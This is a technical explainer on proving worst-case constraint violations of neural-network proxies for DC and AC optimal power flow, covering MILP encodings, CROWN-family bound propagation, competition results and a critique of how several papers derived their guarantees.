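Some ReLUs don't need a binary variable. If u ≤ 0, the ReLU is off throughout the domain and h = 0. If l ≥ 0, it is always on and h = v. Tjeng and colleagues call such a ReLU stable. The other steps in the network are already linear, so the whole network becomes a MILP with one binary variable for each unstable ReLU.

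### A network that passes four tests

Suppose a network sets one generator's output from a single demand d, which lies between 60 and 100 MW. It has two ReLUs,

h1 = max(0, d − 70) and h2 = max(0, d − 90),

and its output is 70 + h1 + 0.5·h2. The generator's limit is 100 MW. A tester who tries demands of 65, 75, 85 and 95 MW gets outputs of 70, 75, 85 and 97.5 MW and finds no violation.

With two ReLUs there are four on/off patterns, and within each pattern the output is a linear function of d:

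| h1 | h2 | Demand (MW) | Output (MW) | Largest output (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 60 to 70 | 70 | 70 |
| on | off | 70 to 90 | d | 90 |
| on | on | 90 to 100 | 1.5d − 45 | 105 |
| off | on | impossible | – | – |

The largest output is 105 MW, at d = 100, so the worst-case violation is 5 MW. The output passes the limit at a demand of about 96.7 MW, just above the highest demand the tester tried.

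To write the same search as a MILP, one needs the range of each ReLU's input. The first, d − 70, runs from −10 to 30, and the second, d − 90, from −30 to 10. The program is then to maximise 70 + h1 + 0.5·h2 for 60 ≤ d ≤ 100, subject to

h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ d − 70, h1 ≤ 30·a1, h1 ≤ d − 70 + 10·(1 − a1)

h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ d − 90, h2 ≤ 10·a2, h2 ≤ d − 90 + 30·(1 − a2).

The solver returns d = 100, a1 = a2 = 1 and an output of 105 MW. Listing the patterns by hand works for two ReLUs, but a network with 150 ReLUs has more than 10^45 patterns.

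### Why tight bounds matter

MILP solvers avoid going through every pattern by using branch and bound. The solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. The maximum of this relaxed problem is an upper bound on the true worst case. Combining the last two inequalities to eliminate a gives

h ≤ u·(v − l)/(u − l).

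This is the straight line from (v, h) = (l, 0) to (u, u). The relaxed ReLU can therefore take any value in the triangle between this line and the true function, and the triangle grows as l and u move apart.

In the generator example, the relaxed problem with the correct ranges gives a maximum of 105 MW, so the solver finishes without trying any pattern. If the range for both ReLUs were set to −100 to 100, the encoding would still be exact, but the relaxed maximum would be 162.5 MW. The solver would have to split the problem into cases to rule out a violation of 62.5 MW.

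Ranges are harder to find in deeper layers. Suppose a ReLU in a second layer has the input h1 − 2·h2 − 5. Interval arithmetic, the quickest method, combines the extremes of h1 (0 to 30) and h2 (0 to 10) and gives a range of −25 to 25. The upper end requires h1 = 30 and h2 = 0 at the same time, but h1 reaches 30 only at d = 100, where h2 is 10. The relaxed linear program accounts for the shared input d and gives −10 to 17.5. The full MILP gives the true range, −5 to 15.

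The upper end of that range also shows how branching works. The relaxed maximum of 17.5 occurs at d = 90, where the relaxation allows h1 to be 22.5 although its real value is 20. The solver corrects this with one split, on a1. With a1 = 0, the demand can't exceed 70 MW and the ReLU's input is at most −5. With a1 = 1, h1 must equal d − 70, and the maximum is 15.

In larger problems the solver keeps splitting, and it discards any case whose upper bound is below the largest violation it has already found. The difference between that violation and the highest remaining upper bound is the optimality gap. When the gap is zero, that violation is the exact worst case. If the solver runs out of time first, the highest remaining upper bound is still a valid guarantee, though a looser one.

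Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of loose bounds on a classifier of handwritten digits. Their full method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced each pair l and u with a symmetric range from −M to M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the average rose to 4,598 seconds, mostly spent computing the bounds. The number of cases in the main search rose from about 2 to about 1,280.

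### The first exact results for grid proxies

Venzke and colleagues adapted this encoding to networks that predict DC-OPF solutions. To their knowledge, they were the first to compute exact worst cases for such networks over an entire input domain. They used seven test grids with 9 to 300 buses and let each load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each grid, they solved the DC-OPF for 100,000 load samples and kept 20% of them for testing.

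The networks had three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and predicted the output of every generator except the slack generator. During training, Venzke and colleagues gradually set the smallest weights to zero until 20% were left, because sparse weights make the MILP easier to solve. In the earlier study of classifiers, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis had found that the same sparsity reduced the average solve time on a nine-bus grid from 5.5 to 0.3 seconds and test accuracy from 98.3% to 97.8%.

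For the ranges l and u, they began with interval arithmetic, tightened the results with relaxed linear programs and then tightened them again with full MILPs. Additional integer variables let the solver choose which limit to break, so one MILP finds the worst violation across all the generators and another finds the worst across all the lines. The table compares their results, in megawatts, with the largest violation in all 100,000 samples:

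| Buses | Generators: samples | Generators: worst case | Lines: samples | Lines: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the networks had a low mean absolute error on the test set, 0.31% of the generators' ranges, and the largest generator violation in each test sample averaged 8.2 MW. The worst-case generator violation was 997.8 MW, almost a quarter of the grid's maximum load and nearly seven times the largest sampled violation. For the lines, the worst case was 33 times the largest sampled violation. The largest sampled violations were close to the worst case only on the nine-bus grid, which has three loads.

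On the 57-bus grid, the MILP showed that no loads in the domain lead to a line violation.

Venzke and colleagues trained five networks per grid and report averages, so 997.8 MW is the mean of five worst cases and not a guarantee for any one network. An operator would need the worst case for the network in use.

The slack generator had the worst generator violation in 18 of the 35 networks. The errors of all the other generators can add up at the slack generator. On the 118-bus grid, if the outputs predicted for the 18 generators were each 50 MW too low, the slack generator would have to supply an additional 900 MW. In 24 of the 35 networks, the worst line violation was on a line connected directly to the slack bus.

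On a laptop, tightening the bounds took 3.4 minutes on average and solving the two MILPs took another 1.4 minutes. The same paper also bounds the distance to the optimal dispatch and the extra cost, which requires a harder MILP that includes the optimality conditions.

### Training on a wider range than the one in use

The loads that caused the worst violations were at the boundary of the domain, so Venzke and colleagues recomputed the guarantees over smaller domains for the grids with 39, 57 and 118 buses, without changing the neural networks. They raised the lower end of each load's range and lowered the upper end by the same amount. When that amount was 8% of the load's maximum, each load varied between 68% and 92% of its maximum, and every worst-case guarantee for the three grids fell below 20% of its original value.

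The two-ReLU network behaves the same way. Over demands from 68 to 92 MW, its largest output is 93 MW, so the violation disappears. The network is no better than before, and the guarantee no longer covers a demand of 100 MW.

Venzke and colleagues conclude that if a network's worst case is unacceptable, one can retrain it on a wider domain than the one in which it will operate. A network for a grid whose loads stay between 68% and 92% would then be trained on loads from 60% to 100%. If the loads range from 60% to 100%, the same margin would mean training on 52% to 108%. But Venzke and colleagues excluded loads above 100% because they often left the DC-OPF without a solution, and without a solution there is no correct dispatch for the network to learn.

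The experiment supports this remedy only indirectly. Shrinking the domain can never increase the worst case, however the network was trained. With 99 loads, trimming 8% at each end removes almost all of the domain, leaving only about 10^−22 of the original volume. Measuring the benefit of wider training itself would require training a second network on 68% to 92% and comparing the two over that range. Venzke and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

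### ReLUs fixed from the data

Venzke and colleagues solved all the MILPs for constraint violations to a gap of zero and describe the resulting guarantees as exact, but one of their shortcuts casts doubt on this. If a ReLU was on for all the training and test samples, or off for all of them, they fixed it in that state in the MILP and removed its binary variable. On average, they fixed 17.1% of the ReLUs as on and 39.4% as off, or about 85 of the 150 in each network. A ReLU that stayed in one state for all the samples may still switch elsewhere in the domain.

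Suppose the samples for the two-ReLU network were 65, 75 and 85 MW. The second ReLU is off in all three, so the engineer sets a2 = 0. If the four inequalities for that ReLU remain in the program, they now require d ≤ 90, and the solver reports a largest output of 90 MW. If the engineer deletes the inequalities and writes h2 = 0, the solver still considers d = 100 but calculates an output of 100 MW there. Either way, the result appears to prove that the generator stays within its limit, but the true worst case is a 5 MW violation.

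When the domain has many dimensions, a ReLU can be off in all 100,000 samples and still switch on elsewhere in the domain. For example, suppose a ReLU switches on when the average of 99 equally large loads exceeds 90% of the maximum. Independent random loads practically never average that much, so the ReLU would almost certainly be off in every sample, although it is on whenever all the loads are near their maximum. Venzke and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the values of each load evenly over its range but still combines the loads at random. They also found that the worst cases lie at the boundary of the domain, where a random sample is least likely to show a ReLU switching.

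Venzke and colleagues attribute the shortcut to Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. But Xiao and colleagues call a ReLU stable only if its state is the same for every permitted input, which verifiers establish by computing bounds. They use training data in a separate step, where they replace a ReLU with a constant zero if it is on for fewer than 10% of the training images, and with the identity function if it is off for fewer than 10%. This changes the network itself, so the network they verify is also the one in use. Venzke and colleagues fixed the ReLUs only in the MILP, so the ReLUs in the real network can still switch.

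The consequences depend on how the shortcut was implemented. If it kept the inequalities and fixed only the binary variables, the MILP leaves out some inputs but describes the network correctly at the rest. Every violation it found is then real, and the samples did underestimate the worst case by at least the factors in the table, but the numbers are no longer proven upper bounds. This would most weaken the result for the lines on the 57-bus grid, which is that no input causes a violation. If the shortcut replaced the ReLUs with fixed functions, the calculated violations could be too high or too low, and checking them would require running the real network on the reported loads.

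The bound tightening could have supplied the missing proof. If the upper bound on a ReLU's input is zero or less, the ReLU is always off, provided that the bound was calculated without assuming the fixed states. Venzke and colleagues don't say whether they checked the fixed ReLUs against these bounds, and they describe the percentages of fixed ReLUs as based on activation patterns in the dataset. The public description of their archive, *Supplementary Data and Code for "Learning Optimal Power Flow"* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020), states that it reproduces the results but doesn't explain how they treated the fixed ReLUs.

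Later papers from the same group don't settle the question either. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) refer to the 2020 paper for the method. They write a binary variable for every ReLU and don't mention fixing any from data. They trained new networks with three layers of 20 ReLUs, so their results can't confirm the earlier numbers, but the pattern was similar. On the 118-bus grid, their standard network's generator violation averaged 0.66 MW on the test set and reached 572 MW in the worst case.

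Anyone with the original networks could check the fixed ReLUs one layer at a time. For a ReLU that was off in all the samples, the solver maximises its input over the domain and can stop once the upper bound reaches zero. For one that was on in all the samples, it minimises the input and can stop once the lower bound reaches zero. In the first layer, interval arithmetic gives the exact input range for a box of loads without a solver. Any ReLU that fails the check needs its binary variable restored. The checks add at most about 85 problems per network. The 2020 guarantees are best read as unconfirmed upper bounds until someone runs them.

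### Limits on size

Nellikkath, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow*, tried the method on grids with up to 2,869 buses. Their networks had three layers of 50 ReLUs, or of 100 for the largest grid. They predicted all the generators, including the slack, and additional ReLUs kept each output within its limits. Prediction errors therefore appeared as an imbalance between generation and load. The table gives this imbalance as a percentage of the maximum load, after up to five hours of solving:

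| Buses | Largest in the samples | Gradient search | Worst input found by the MILP | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.24 | 13.64 | 14.39 | 14.39 |
| 793 | 8.68 | 28.89 | 29.71 | 61.76 |
| 1,354 | 24.48 | 24.67 | 24.69 | 24.69 |
| 2,869 | 11.91 | 23.00 | 23.01 | 77.75 |

The gradient search starts from the 50 worst samples and repeatedly changes the loads in the direction that increases the imbalance. On every grid it came close to the worst input that the MILP solver found. On the largest grid, the solver raised the worst known imbalance only from 23.00% to 23.01% in five hours, and the upper bound was still 77.75%. Most of the difficulty was in proving that no worse input existed.

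The results on the 300-bus grid depended heavily on the ranges for the ReLUs. After five hours, the upper bound was 41.33% with interval arithmetic and 31.25% with ranges tightened by short MILP runs. With ranges from α,β-CROWN, the solver closed the gap at 14.39% in about two hours. None of the three methods closed it on the grids with 793 and 2,869 buses.

These times are much longer than the 1.4 minutes that Venzke and colleagues reported as an average over their grids. Their tests included the same 300-bus grid and networks with the same hidden layers. The experiments differ in several ways, including what they measured. But most weights in the earlier networks were zero, and fixing 85 of the 150 ReLUs left at most 65 binary variables. Some of the speed in the 2020 results may therefore have come from the step that lacks a proof.

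Grid size is a poor predictor of solving time. Nellikkath and colleagues found the exact worst imbalance for the 1,354-bus grid in 147 seconds but could not find it for the 793-bus grid in five hours. The number of unstable ReLUs is a better predictor. Tjeng and colleagues verified two image classifiers with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. One averaged 121 unstable ReLUs and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds.

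The same paper reports that, for a network with 107,496 ReLUs, the solver reached its time limit on only 0.31% of the images. Each query covered a tiny neighbourhood of one image, where most ReLUs can't switch. A load range from 60% to 100% lets many more ReLUs switch, so this result doesn't show that the solver could handle a grid proxy anywhere near that size.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not clearly extended these limits. *Worst-Case Guarantees for DNN Based DCOPF Under High RES Penetration* (2025) covers grids with 6 to 30 buses. *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks* (2026), a graduate student's poster, studies the harder problem of finding the worst-case error when a repair step moves the network's output back to a feasible dispatch. Even with a recent version of Gurobi and bounds from a CROWN-family verifier, the solver found the exact answer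 only for grids with 3 and 14 buses. With 37 buses, the smallest gap was 55%. By Gurobi's usual definition, if the worst error found were 100 MW, the proved upper bound would be 155 MW.

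## Faster bounds for larger networks, and training with them

On the largest grids, the MILP solver spent most of its five hours trying to prove that no worse input existed. Bound propagation reaches a proof faster by giving up exactness at the start. It passes ranges or straight lines through the network using the same matrix multiplications as the network, so a GPU can work on many cases at once. The first bounds are usually loose, and methods in the CROWN family differ mainly in how they tighten them. Because the bounds change gradually with the weights, training can also include them to look for a network with a better guarantee.

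### Intervals and lines

Suppose a network sets one generator's output from a demand d between 60 and 100 MW:

output = 70 + h1 − 0.5·h2, with h1 = max(0, d − 70) and h2 = max(0, d − 90).

The output stays at 70 MW until demand reaches 70 MW, rises to 90 MW at d = 90 and then climbs more slowly to 95 MW at d = 100. If the limit is 97 MW, the output never exceeds it, and a verifier should be able to prove this.

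Interval arithmetic gives h1 a range of 0 to 30 and h2 a range of 0 to 10. Combining the largest h1 with the smallest h2 gives an upper bound on the output of 70 + 30 − 0 = 100 MW. No demand produces this output, but the bound is too high to prove the limit.

CROWN keeps track of the demand by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of two numbers. An upper bound on the output needs a line above h1, which has a positive weight, and a line below h2, which has a negative one. The line above h1 joins the two ends of its range, as in the MILP relaxation:

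h1 ≤ 0.75(d − 60).

Below h2, one can use any line

h2 ≥ α(d − 90), with α between 0 and 1.

When d is above 90, this line can't exceed the ReLU because α is at most 1. When d is below 90, the line is zero or negative and the ReLU is zero. Substituting both lines gives

output ≤ 70 + 0.75(d − 60) − 0.5α(d − 90).

The right-hand side increases with d for every permitted α, so its maximum is at d = 100, where it equals 100 − 5α.

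Basic CROWN chooses α by a fixed rule. A common rule sets α to 0 if the negative part of the ReLU's input range is longer than the positive part, and to 1 otherwise. This leaves the smaller area between the line and the ReLU. The input of h2 runs from −30 to 10, so the rule picks α = 0 and the bound is 100 MW, no better than the interval bound.

In a network with several layers, CROWN works backwards from the output, which it writes as a linear function of the last layer's ReLUs. It replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight, and then writes each ReLU's input in terms of the layer before. It repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. The lines depend on the range of each ReLU's input, so CROWN first computes those ranges in the same way, starting from the first layer.

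### Choosing the slopes

α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient descent. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without making the result unsound. In the generator example, the bound of 100 − 5α falls to 97 MW at α = 0.6, which already proves the limit. At α = 1 it is 95 MW, the true maximum.

The best slope is often somewhere between 0 and 1, and it can differ for the upper and lower bounds. The previous section's example of a ReLU in a second layer, with input h1 − 2·h2 − 5, shows how the methods compare:

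| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −25 | 25 |
| CROWN with the fixed rule | −15 | 25 |
| α-CROWN | −10 | 17.5 |
| Exact range | −5 | 15 |

The best slope is 0.5 for h1 at the lower end and 0.375 for h2 at the upper end. These slopes give the same range as the relaxed linear program, because both methods use the same triangle around each ReLU. α-CROWN finds the range without a linear programming solver.

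Even the best lines can leave a gap between the computed bound and the true minimum. Suppose the generator must also stay above 69 MW. Its true minimum is 70 MW, but the highest lower bound that α-CROWN can reach is 68.75 MW, with a slope of 0.125 for h1, so the verifier must return "unknown". Plain intervals give a lower bound of 65 MW, and the fixed rule gives only 60 MW.

### Splitting a ReLU

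β-CROWN closes such gaps by branch and bound. It splits a ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case and bounds the rest of the network with lines in each.

We can check the lower limit of 69 MW by splitting on h2. If h2 is off, the output is 70 + h1, which is at least 70 MW. If h2 is on, the output is 70 + h1 − 0.5(d − 90). Since h1 is at least d − 70, the output is at least 0.5d + 45, which is never below 75 MW for demands between 60 and 100 MW. The output is above 69 MW in both cases, so the property holds.

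The 75 MW bound occurs at d = 60, although h2 is on only when d is above 90. The verifier minimised over the whole box, including demands at which h2 is off. This did no harm here, but it would make the split useless for proving the upper limit. With h2 off, the output is at most 70 + 0.75(d − 60), and over the whole box this still reaches 100 MW at d = 100, where h2 is on.

β-CROWN brings in the missing condition, d ≤ 90, with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Chevalier and colleagues extend this technique to linear grid constraints, such as power balance and line limits. The bound becomes

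output ≤ 70 + 0.75(d − 60) + β(90 − d).

The added term is never negative in the "off" case, so the bound remains valid. At d = 100 the term is −10β, and the maximum over the box falls to 100 − 10β for β up to 0.75. Setting β to 0.3 gives a bound of 97 MW, which is enough to prove the limit, and setting it to 0.75 gives 92.5 MW. In the "on" case the bound is 95 MW without any multiplier.

With a single input, one could cut the range at 90 MW. But the inputs that switch off a ReLU in a deeper layer can form an irregular region that no box describes. The multiplier accounts for the condition without changing the box.

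After each split, the verifier improves the slopes and multipliers together by gradient steps, and it can drop a case as soon as the bound passes the limit. On their four-bus grid, Chevalier and colleagues measured 53 microseconds for one gradient step on a single processor thread and 21 milliseconds for solving the full MILP. A proof that takes 100 steps would therefore be about four times as fast as solving the MILP, but only for the two loosest line limits, where no splitting was needed.

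### Products, squares and magnitudes

Once the verifier splits a ReLU at zero, each piece is exactly linear. The AC power-flow equations contain squares and products, which stay curved however often the verifier splits them. For example, the line that bounds x² from above between x = −1 and x = 1 joins the two endpoints, so it equals 1 everywhere, while x² is 0 at x = 0. Splitting at zero gives two lines and reduces the largest gap from 1 to 0.25. Each further halving of the pieces divides the gap by four but never removes it.

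GenBaB extends branch and bound to functions like these. As Giraud and colleagues explain, it looks for the split point, not necessarily zero, that gives the tightest bounding lines. With enough splits, the bound can come arbitrarily close to the true worst case. But if the limit being checked equals the worst case exactly, the verifier may never finish.

Power is a product of voltage and current. A McCormick relaxation bounds a product z = x·y with four linear inequalities, using the lower and upper ends of each factor's range:

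z ≥ xL·y + yL·x − xL·yL

z ≥ xU·y + yU·x − xU·yU

z ≤ xU·y + yL·x − xU·yL

z ≤ xL·y + yU·x − xL·yU.

Engineers usually state these quantities per unit (pu), as multiples of a reference value. The reference for voltage is the nominal voltage, and the reference for power on standard test grids is usually 100 MW. Suppose a voltage lies between 0.9 and 1.1 pu and a current between 0 and 2 pu. When both are 1 pu, their product is 1 pu, but the inequalities allow anything from 0.9 to 1.1 pu. The largest possible error is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, here 0.2 × 2 / 4 = 0.1 pu. If the voltage range were 10 pu wide and the current range 100 pu wide, the error could be 250 pu, so loose bounds on voltages and currents can produce absurd bounds on power.

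Voltages and currents in an AC grid also have a real and an imaginary part, and many limits apply to the magnitude, √(a² + b²). During training, Giraud and colleagues replace the magnitude with simpler upper and lower bounds. The upper bound is the larger component plus 0.414 times the smaller one. The lower bound is the larger component or the sum of the two divided by √2, whichever is greater. For components of 4 and 3, the true magnitude is 5, the lower bound is 4.95 and the upper bound is 5.24. The error can be up to about 8%, so at some angles the upper bound for a voltage of 1.00 pu is 1.08 pu.

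### From yes or no to a worst-case bound

α,β-CROWN determines whether a quantity stays below a given threshold. To find the size of the worst violation, Giraud and colleagues call it repeatedly in a binary search, which keeps a lower and an upper end and tests the threshold halfway between them.

Suppose the generator's limit were 90 MW, so that the true worst violation is 5 MW, and suppose CROWN has already proved that it is at most 16 MW. The search could then go as follows:

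| Threshold tested | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 MW | proved | 0 to 8 MW |
| 4 MW | counterexample with a 5 MW violation | 5 to 8 MW |
| 6.5 MW | proved | 5 to 6.5 MW |
| 5.75 MW | proved | 5 to 5.75 MW |

Both ends of this range are reliable because the upper end is proven and the lower end is a violation that anyone can reproduce by running the network.

If the verifier times out on a threshold, the algorithm raises the lower end of the range to that threshold and keeps the upper end. Suppose the true worst violation is 5 MW. The first query, at 8 MW, times out, and the verifier then proves that the violation cannot exceed 12, 10, 9 and finally 8.5 MW. The search ends with a range of 8 to 8.5 MW, which looks almost exact, but the verifier never showed that a violation of 8 MW exists. The search won't go back to smaller thresholds even if there is time left. After a timeout,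 the only guarantees are the proved upper limit and any violation found at a concrete input.

If every query times out, the search returns its starting value, so that value must also be a proved bound.

### The verification competition

VNN-COMP (2021) gave α,β-CROWN its award for the highest overall score, and the tool won again five years later. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 questions in total. Each benchmark contributes at most 100 points to a tool's score, however many questions it contains. The table lists the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier:

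| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

SuperSimple runs a gradient attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Part of the difference comes from benchmarks SuperSimple did not handle, since the organisers count it as taking part in only 17. Still, proving that there are no violations seems to require much more complex methods than finding them.

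Vibecheck came a close second. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines bound propagation, MILP and a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs. It has no incorrect answers on record, but the competition can only detect a false proof if someone knows the right answer or another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

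The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. In earlier years, an input could lie slightly outside the domain and still count, so two contradictory answers could both be correct. In 2026, the input had to lie exactly within the domain. If the network's output for that input violated the constraint only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the result no longer counted as evidence against another tool's proof.

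One of the benchmarks, from power systems, has nine networks that predict AC-OPF solutions, with up to 680,000 parameters, and 69 questions about power balance, line limits, generator limits and voltages. Each question concerns changes around one load profile with a known feasible solution, so success on the benchmark doesn't show that a verifier could cover an operating range of 60% to 100% for every load.

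A separate event covers networks that control a physical system over time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its four tools and 12 test problems. In one problem, a network controls a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds while the car in front brakes, and the tool must show that the gap stays safe for five seconds. The network makes 50 decisions in that time, and the looseness in one step's bounds carries over to the next. CROWN-Reach handles this by combining CROWN's lines with polynomial approximations of the car's motion that include an error bound. Grid operators face a related problem with ramping limits, which restrict how much a generator's output can change from one dispatch to the next. Giraud and colleagues leave ramping limits to future work.

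### Penalties at sampled inputs

Before anyone trained grid proxies on CROWN bounds, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis tried to lower the worst case by adding grid physics to the training loss. They trained DC-OPF networks for grids with 39, 118 and 162 buses. For one group of networks, the loss included a penalty that grew linearly, quadratically or exponentially with the violation of generator limits. For another, it penalized departures from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that every optimal DC-OPF solution satisfies.

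These penalties don't require a solved example. Out of 100,000 load samples, 20,000 had solutions for training and testing, and another 50,000 served only to calculate the penalty. After training, a MILP found the worst violation over the whole domain. The table gives the generator violations in megawatts:

| Buses | Worst case: standard | Worst case: KKT | Test average: standard | Test average: KKT |
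|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 365 | 133 | 2.58 | 0.92 |
| 118 | 572 | 209 | 0.66 | 3.01 |
| 162 | 1,725 | 696 | 8.65 | 5.34 |

The worst-case violation fell by about 60% on all three grids. On the 118-bus grid, the average violation more than quadrupled, so a developer who looked only at the test set would have rejected the network with the better guarantee. Training took almost three times as long as it did for the standard networks.

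A MILP solved to a gap of zero gives the exact worst case, so a fall in these numbers means the networks' outputs improved. But Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis tried several weightings of the penalties and kept the ones with the lowest worst-case generator violation. The table therefore shows the results of this search, and a single training run might do less well.

The penalties still applied only at sampled inputs. A later method from the same group found the worst inputs by solving MILPs during training, but Giraud and colleagues describe this as too slow for large networks.

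### Training on the bound itself

Giraud and colleagues train with a loss that includes a CROWN bound on the worst violation. They compare two kinds of AC-OPF proxy on grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses.

The "power" network predicts the active power and voltage magnitude of each generator. A conventional power-flow solver then computes the rest of the grid's state, so the result always serves the full load. Bound propagation doesn't work on this solver because it repeats a calculation until it converges rather than applying a fixed formula. The guarantees therefore cover only the generator settings that the network predicts, not voltages at other buses or flows on lines.

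The voltage network predicts the real and imaginary parts of the voltage at every bus. Multiplying these by a fixed matrix gives the currents, and multiplying voltages by currents gives the power at each bus. Every quantity is now an explicit formula, so a verifier can bound line currents and reactive power as well. A line's current depends only on the voltages at its two ends, so the verifier can ignore most of the network's outputs when it checks a single line. Because it needs no power-flow solver, the voltage network computes a full grid state 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as a conventional AC-OPF solver, compared with 40 to 140 times for the power network.

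All the networks have three hidden layers, with 75 to 250 ReLUs in each. For each grid and each type of network, Giraud and colleagues trained one version with ordinary penalties at the sampled inputs and another with the worst-case penalty added. The worst-case penalty is the average of the CROWN bounds over all generators, buses or lines. To save time, they used fixed slopes during training and left α-CROWN and splitting until afterwards.

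Training makes 1,000 passes through the data. For the voltage network, the first 50 use only the ordinary loss, so that the predictions are roughly right before the bounds are introduced. The penalty on voltages and currents then starts, and the penalty on generator power starts after pass 300. This order helps because the McCormick relaxation of power becomes tighter as the ranges for voltage and current shrink. From then on, the training program updates these ranges every 50 passes. After pass 500, it also sets half of the weights to zero, as it does in the standard networks.

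The additional training time is moderate. On the 793-bus grid, training the voltage network took 28.3 hours instead of 19.9. Training the power networks was not noticeably slower.

After training, α,β-CROWN and the binary search produced the final bounds, using the nonlinear equations directly. The time limit was 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the two larger ones.

For the power networks, the worst-case penalty reduced the bound on generator voltage violations to 0.10 pu or less on every grid. On the 118-bus grid the bound was zero, which proves that the predicted generator voltages stay within their limits. The bounds on generator power fell too, from 2.37 to 1.31 pu on the smallest grid and from 38.86 to 4.11 pu on the largest. On the 57-bus and 300-bus grids, the figures from Giraud and colleagues give a reduction of only about 45%, leaving about 55% of the original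 bound, although they report a reduction of 55% or more.

The table shows the voltage violations for the voltage networks, in pu. The sampled values are the largest among 5,000 test inputs:

| Buses | Sampled: standard | Sampled: with penalty | Proved bound: standard | Proved bound: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
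| 793 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The bounds on line currents fell by at least a factor of seven. On the 57-bus grid, the bound reached zero, so no load in the domain leads to a predicted line overload. On the 793-bus grid, the bound on generator power fell from 3,820 to 4.66 pu.

### Safer outputs or tighter bounds

The 0.35 pu bound on the 793-bus grid is a valid guarantee about the voltages that the network predicts. It does not follow that the penalty reduced the worst voltage violation by a factor of 150. With the sampled maximum as a lower bound, the true worst case lies

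between 0.01 and 53.0 pu for the standard network, and

between 0.05 and 0.35 pu for the network with the penalty.

These ranges overlap, so the true worst case might have fallen from 20 to 0.1 pu or risen from 0.03 to 0.3 pu.

A bound can fall a lot without any change in the network's outputs. For example, we can add two copies of h2 to the generator network's output, one multiplied by 50 and the other by −50. They cancel at every demand, so the output still never exceeds 95 MW. But interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent, which raises the upper bound from 100 to 600 MW. If training then shrank these two weights to zero at the same rate, the bound would fall back to 100 MW while every output stayed the same.

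Real training can do something similar by shrinking weights that mostly cancel each other, or by making ReLUs stable. The penalty falls when the bound falls, whether because the outputs are safer or because the network is easier to analyse.

The test samples show little sign of safer outputs. Giraud and colleagues report the largest sampled violation of active power, reactive power, line current and voltage for each of the four grids. In these 16 comparisons for the voltage networks, the penalty raised the maximum in nine, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in two. Samples are a weak test of the worst case, especially here, because the sampled loads tend to rise and fall together, while the proofs cover a box in which they vary independently. The worst case could have improved in corners of the box that were not sampled. But the sampled results don't support Giraud and colleagues' conclusion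 that the penalty taught the network to follow the feasible solutions more precisely.

Some of the bounds for the standard networks are also too large to be useful as a baseline. On the 793-bus grid, 3,820 pu of generator power is about 382,000 MW, nearly 29 times the grid's total nominal load. Giraud and colleagues attribute the large power bounds mainly to loose relaxations and to time limits that cut off the search. A longer search could lower the bounds for the standard networks, which would reduce the apparent gain.

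Image classifiers present the same problem. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks specially trained to make their robustness provable. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network, and it still timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions. For one pair of networks, it proved the smaller one robust on 66.0% of the images and the wider one on 60.3%, but it timed out on 6.6% and 14.3%, respectively. The difference in timeouts is larger than the difference in proofs, so these results don't show which network is robust on more images.

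Several checks could separate the two effects in the grid networks. The binary search already produces counterexamples, and the largest violation among them would give a better lower bound than the test samples do. A gradient search on both versions could also help, since on other grid proxies it came close to the worst input that a MILP could find. Finding a violation of several pu in the standard network would confirm that the penalty made the outputs safer.

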